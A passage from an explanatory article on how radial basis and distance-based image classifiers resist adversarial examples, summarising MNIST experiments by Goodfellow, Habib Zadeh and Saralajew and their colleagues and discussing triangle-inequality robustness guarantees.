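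They used this attack to test MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with radial basis detectors attached to their hidden layers. The detectors' threshold was set to reject 10% of unaltered images. They counted a rejected adversarial image as a correct answer, so accuracy at first rose slightly as the perturbations grew, because slightly altered images landed far from any stored point and the detectors rejected them. With larger perturbations, the images landed near the stored points of a wrong class and accuracy fell, though more slowly than for an undefended network.

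### Often wrong, seldom confident

Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow radial basis network on MNIST, with one output per class and no hidden layers. Their fast gradient sign attack, with a step of 0.25 per pixel, made it misclassify 55.4% of the test images. That is fewer than the 99.9% for a one-layer softmax classifier, but still more than half. The confidence was very different. It averaged 60.6% on clean images and 1.2% on the mistakes, whereas the softmax classifier's mistakes averaged 79.3%. (A ten-way softmax can't have a confidence below 10%, so the network's outputs must be separate scores that don't sum to one.)

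The confidence is low because of the size of the step. If each of the 784 pixels moves 0.25 farther from a unit's centre, the squared distance grows by at least 49. Unless the bandwidth is large, this reduces the unit's output to almost zero.

They also fed Gaussian noise to several MNIST networks and counted an error whenever a network gave any class more than 50%:

| Network | Noise images with an error | Average confidence in errors |
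|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| One-layer softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Shallow radial basis network | 0% | – |

Goodfellow and colleagues call radial basis networks naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled. Their experiment supports this only for the fast gradient sign attack, which isn't designed to produce a confident mistake. An attacker who aimed at the centre of another class would get higher confidence but would need a larger perturbation.

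A radial basis unit responds only to inputs near one point, so it doesn't recognise the same digit after a substantial shift or rotation. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes attempts to get around this with deep networks of quadratic units, including deep radial basis networks. Every network whose response curved enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its own training set.

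### Distances between features

Most later work avoids this drawback by first computing features with an ordinary network, then measuring distances between those features. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used a small convolutional network that reduces each MNIST image to ten features. For each class, it applies a learned linear map to the features and measures the distance to that class's centre. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, or rejects the image if that distance is above a threshold.

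To avoid vanishing gradients, they trained on the distances themselves without an exponential. For an image of class y, the loss is

d_y + the sum over the wrong classes j of max(0, λ − d_j)

The first term pulls the image towards its own class's centre, and the second pushes it away from the other centres until it is at least λ from each. Before any rejection, this network classified 99.22% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional network with softmax instead of the distance layer.

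For the attacks, the rejection threshold was set so that accuracy on clean images, counting rejections as errors, fell to 98% or 95%. The attacks targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn for 100 test images. The table gives the average number of those classes reached per image.

| Network | Fast gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Distance, 98% clean accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 |
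| Distance, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Distance, trained with noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Distance, trained with noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that their networks are much more resistant than the softmax network. The second row doesn't fit that conclusion, because the iterative attack reached almost four times as many classes there as on the softmax network. The test was also not a strong one, because the attacks ran with a software package's default settings and the iterative attack reached only one class in nine on an undefended network.

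They also tried the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used to discover adversarial examples, and it usually succeeded on every network. Its perturbations had an average L2 length of about 1.4 for the softmax network and 2.0 for the distance network at 98% clean accuracy. When both had trained on noisy images, the lengths were 2.1 and 3.2. The distance layer therefore made the perturbations about one and a half times as long, a real gain that still left the network far from immune. Some of the altered digits had begun to look like the target class.

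Even these lengths are uncertain. Lowering the threshold shrinks the accepted region, so it cannot shorten the shortest successful perturbation. Yet the average length for the network without noise fell from 2.0 to 1.8 when the threshold went from 98% to 95%. Evidently, either the search did not always find the shortest perturbation or the two averages cover different sets of successes.

The argument that remote inputs get low confidence is also weaker when distance is measured between features rather than pixels. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network that turns 784 pixels into ten features, at least 774 perpendicular directions leave all ten features unchanged. An image can move a long way in those directions and stay the same distance from every class centre. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs the network should reject may have features close to a class centre.

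Despite this, networks with distance layers are often good at recognising when an image is unfamiliar. Saralajew and colleagues cite van Amersfoort and others (2020), who put a radial basis layer on a deep network and used the distance to the nearest centre to measure uncertainty. Saralajew and colleagues add that PIPNet, a prototype network that compares features by dot product instead of distance, is also remarkably good at this. The features may therefore matter as much as the kind of unit.

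### Guarantees from the triangle inequality

If the distances are between images, a perturbation of length e can't change the distance to any stored point by more than e. This guarantees that a nearest-prototype classifier's answer can't change as long as e is less than half the difference between the image's distance to the nearest prototype of the chosen class and its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

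Saralajew and colleagues extend this argument to networks that add up the outputs of several units. Suppose each unit outputs exp(−d/σ), and each class's score is a sum of these outputs with positive weights. A perturbation of length e changes every output by a factor of at most exp(e/σ), so the ratio between two classes' scores changes by at most exp(2e/σ). The answer is safe if

e < (σ/2) × log(score of the chosen class / score of the runner-up)

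If the units have different values of σ, the smallest one applies.

Their own design, classification-by-components, also lets a class gain evidence from the absence of a feature, so being far from a stored loop can count in favour of a 7. They trained several shallow classifiers on MNIST with 20 stored points and attacked them with AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 1. The classifiers included GLVQ, an older method that picks the class of the nearest prototype, and tangent versions that store a flat 12-dimensional surface in place of each point, so that an image can vary along the surface without getting farther from it.

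| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| GLVQ, tangent | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
| Radial basis network | 92.2% | 61.9% | no bound |
| Components | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Components, trained for the guarantee | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Components, tangent | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

These results are more convincing than the earlier ones because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and because the guarantee doesn't depend on any attack. All of the classifiers kept most of their accuracy, even though none was trained on attacked images.

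However, the guarantees are much weaker than the measured robustness. The tangent version of the components classifier withstood the attacks on 84.5% of images, but the formula guarantees robustness for none of them. The proof uses the triangle inequality several times, and each use assumes the worst case, in which the perturbation points directly away from one stored point and directly towards another. In the earlier noise example, the simple rule for nearest prototypes guarantees robustness up to a distance of 0.11, half the true distance to the boundary. The table is for squared distances, which require a further approximation. With plain distances, the components classifier trained for the guarantee has a guaranteed accuracy of 35.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.7%.

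Saralajew and colleagues say it is unclear why the classifiers not trained for robustness resist attack so well. One likely reason is the direction of their boundaries. When the stored points look like digits, the boundary between two classes is roughly perpendicular to the difference between two digits, as in the nearest-centroid classifier that Tanay and Griffin used as their reference for an untilted boundary. An attacker then has to make the image look more like the other digit.

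### What distance costs

So far, classifiers have achieved this kind of robustness only with much lower accuracy or on easy data. The best shallow classifier in the table gets 4.1% of clean MNIST digits wrong, more than four times the error rate of Habib Zadeh and colleagues' small softmax network. Storing whole images also takes a lot of memory. One prototype for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 150 million numbers, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters.

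Placing a deep network before the stored points restores the accuracy, but the guarantee then applies to changes in the network's features rather than in the image. If each unit of change in the image can move the features by up to L, a guarantee that covers feature changes up to e covers only image changes up to e/L, and L can be very large for an ordinary network.

Deep networks with exponential units also remain hard to train. Saralajew and colleagues could not reliably train a deep network with such units on top, because the bandwidths again became too small for the units to learn. Their deep classifier instead compared features by dot product, without radial basis units. It identified 87.8% of the birds in a standard collection of 200 species, more than the earlier prototype networks they compared it with.
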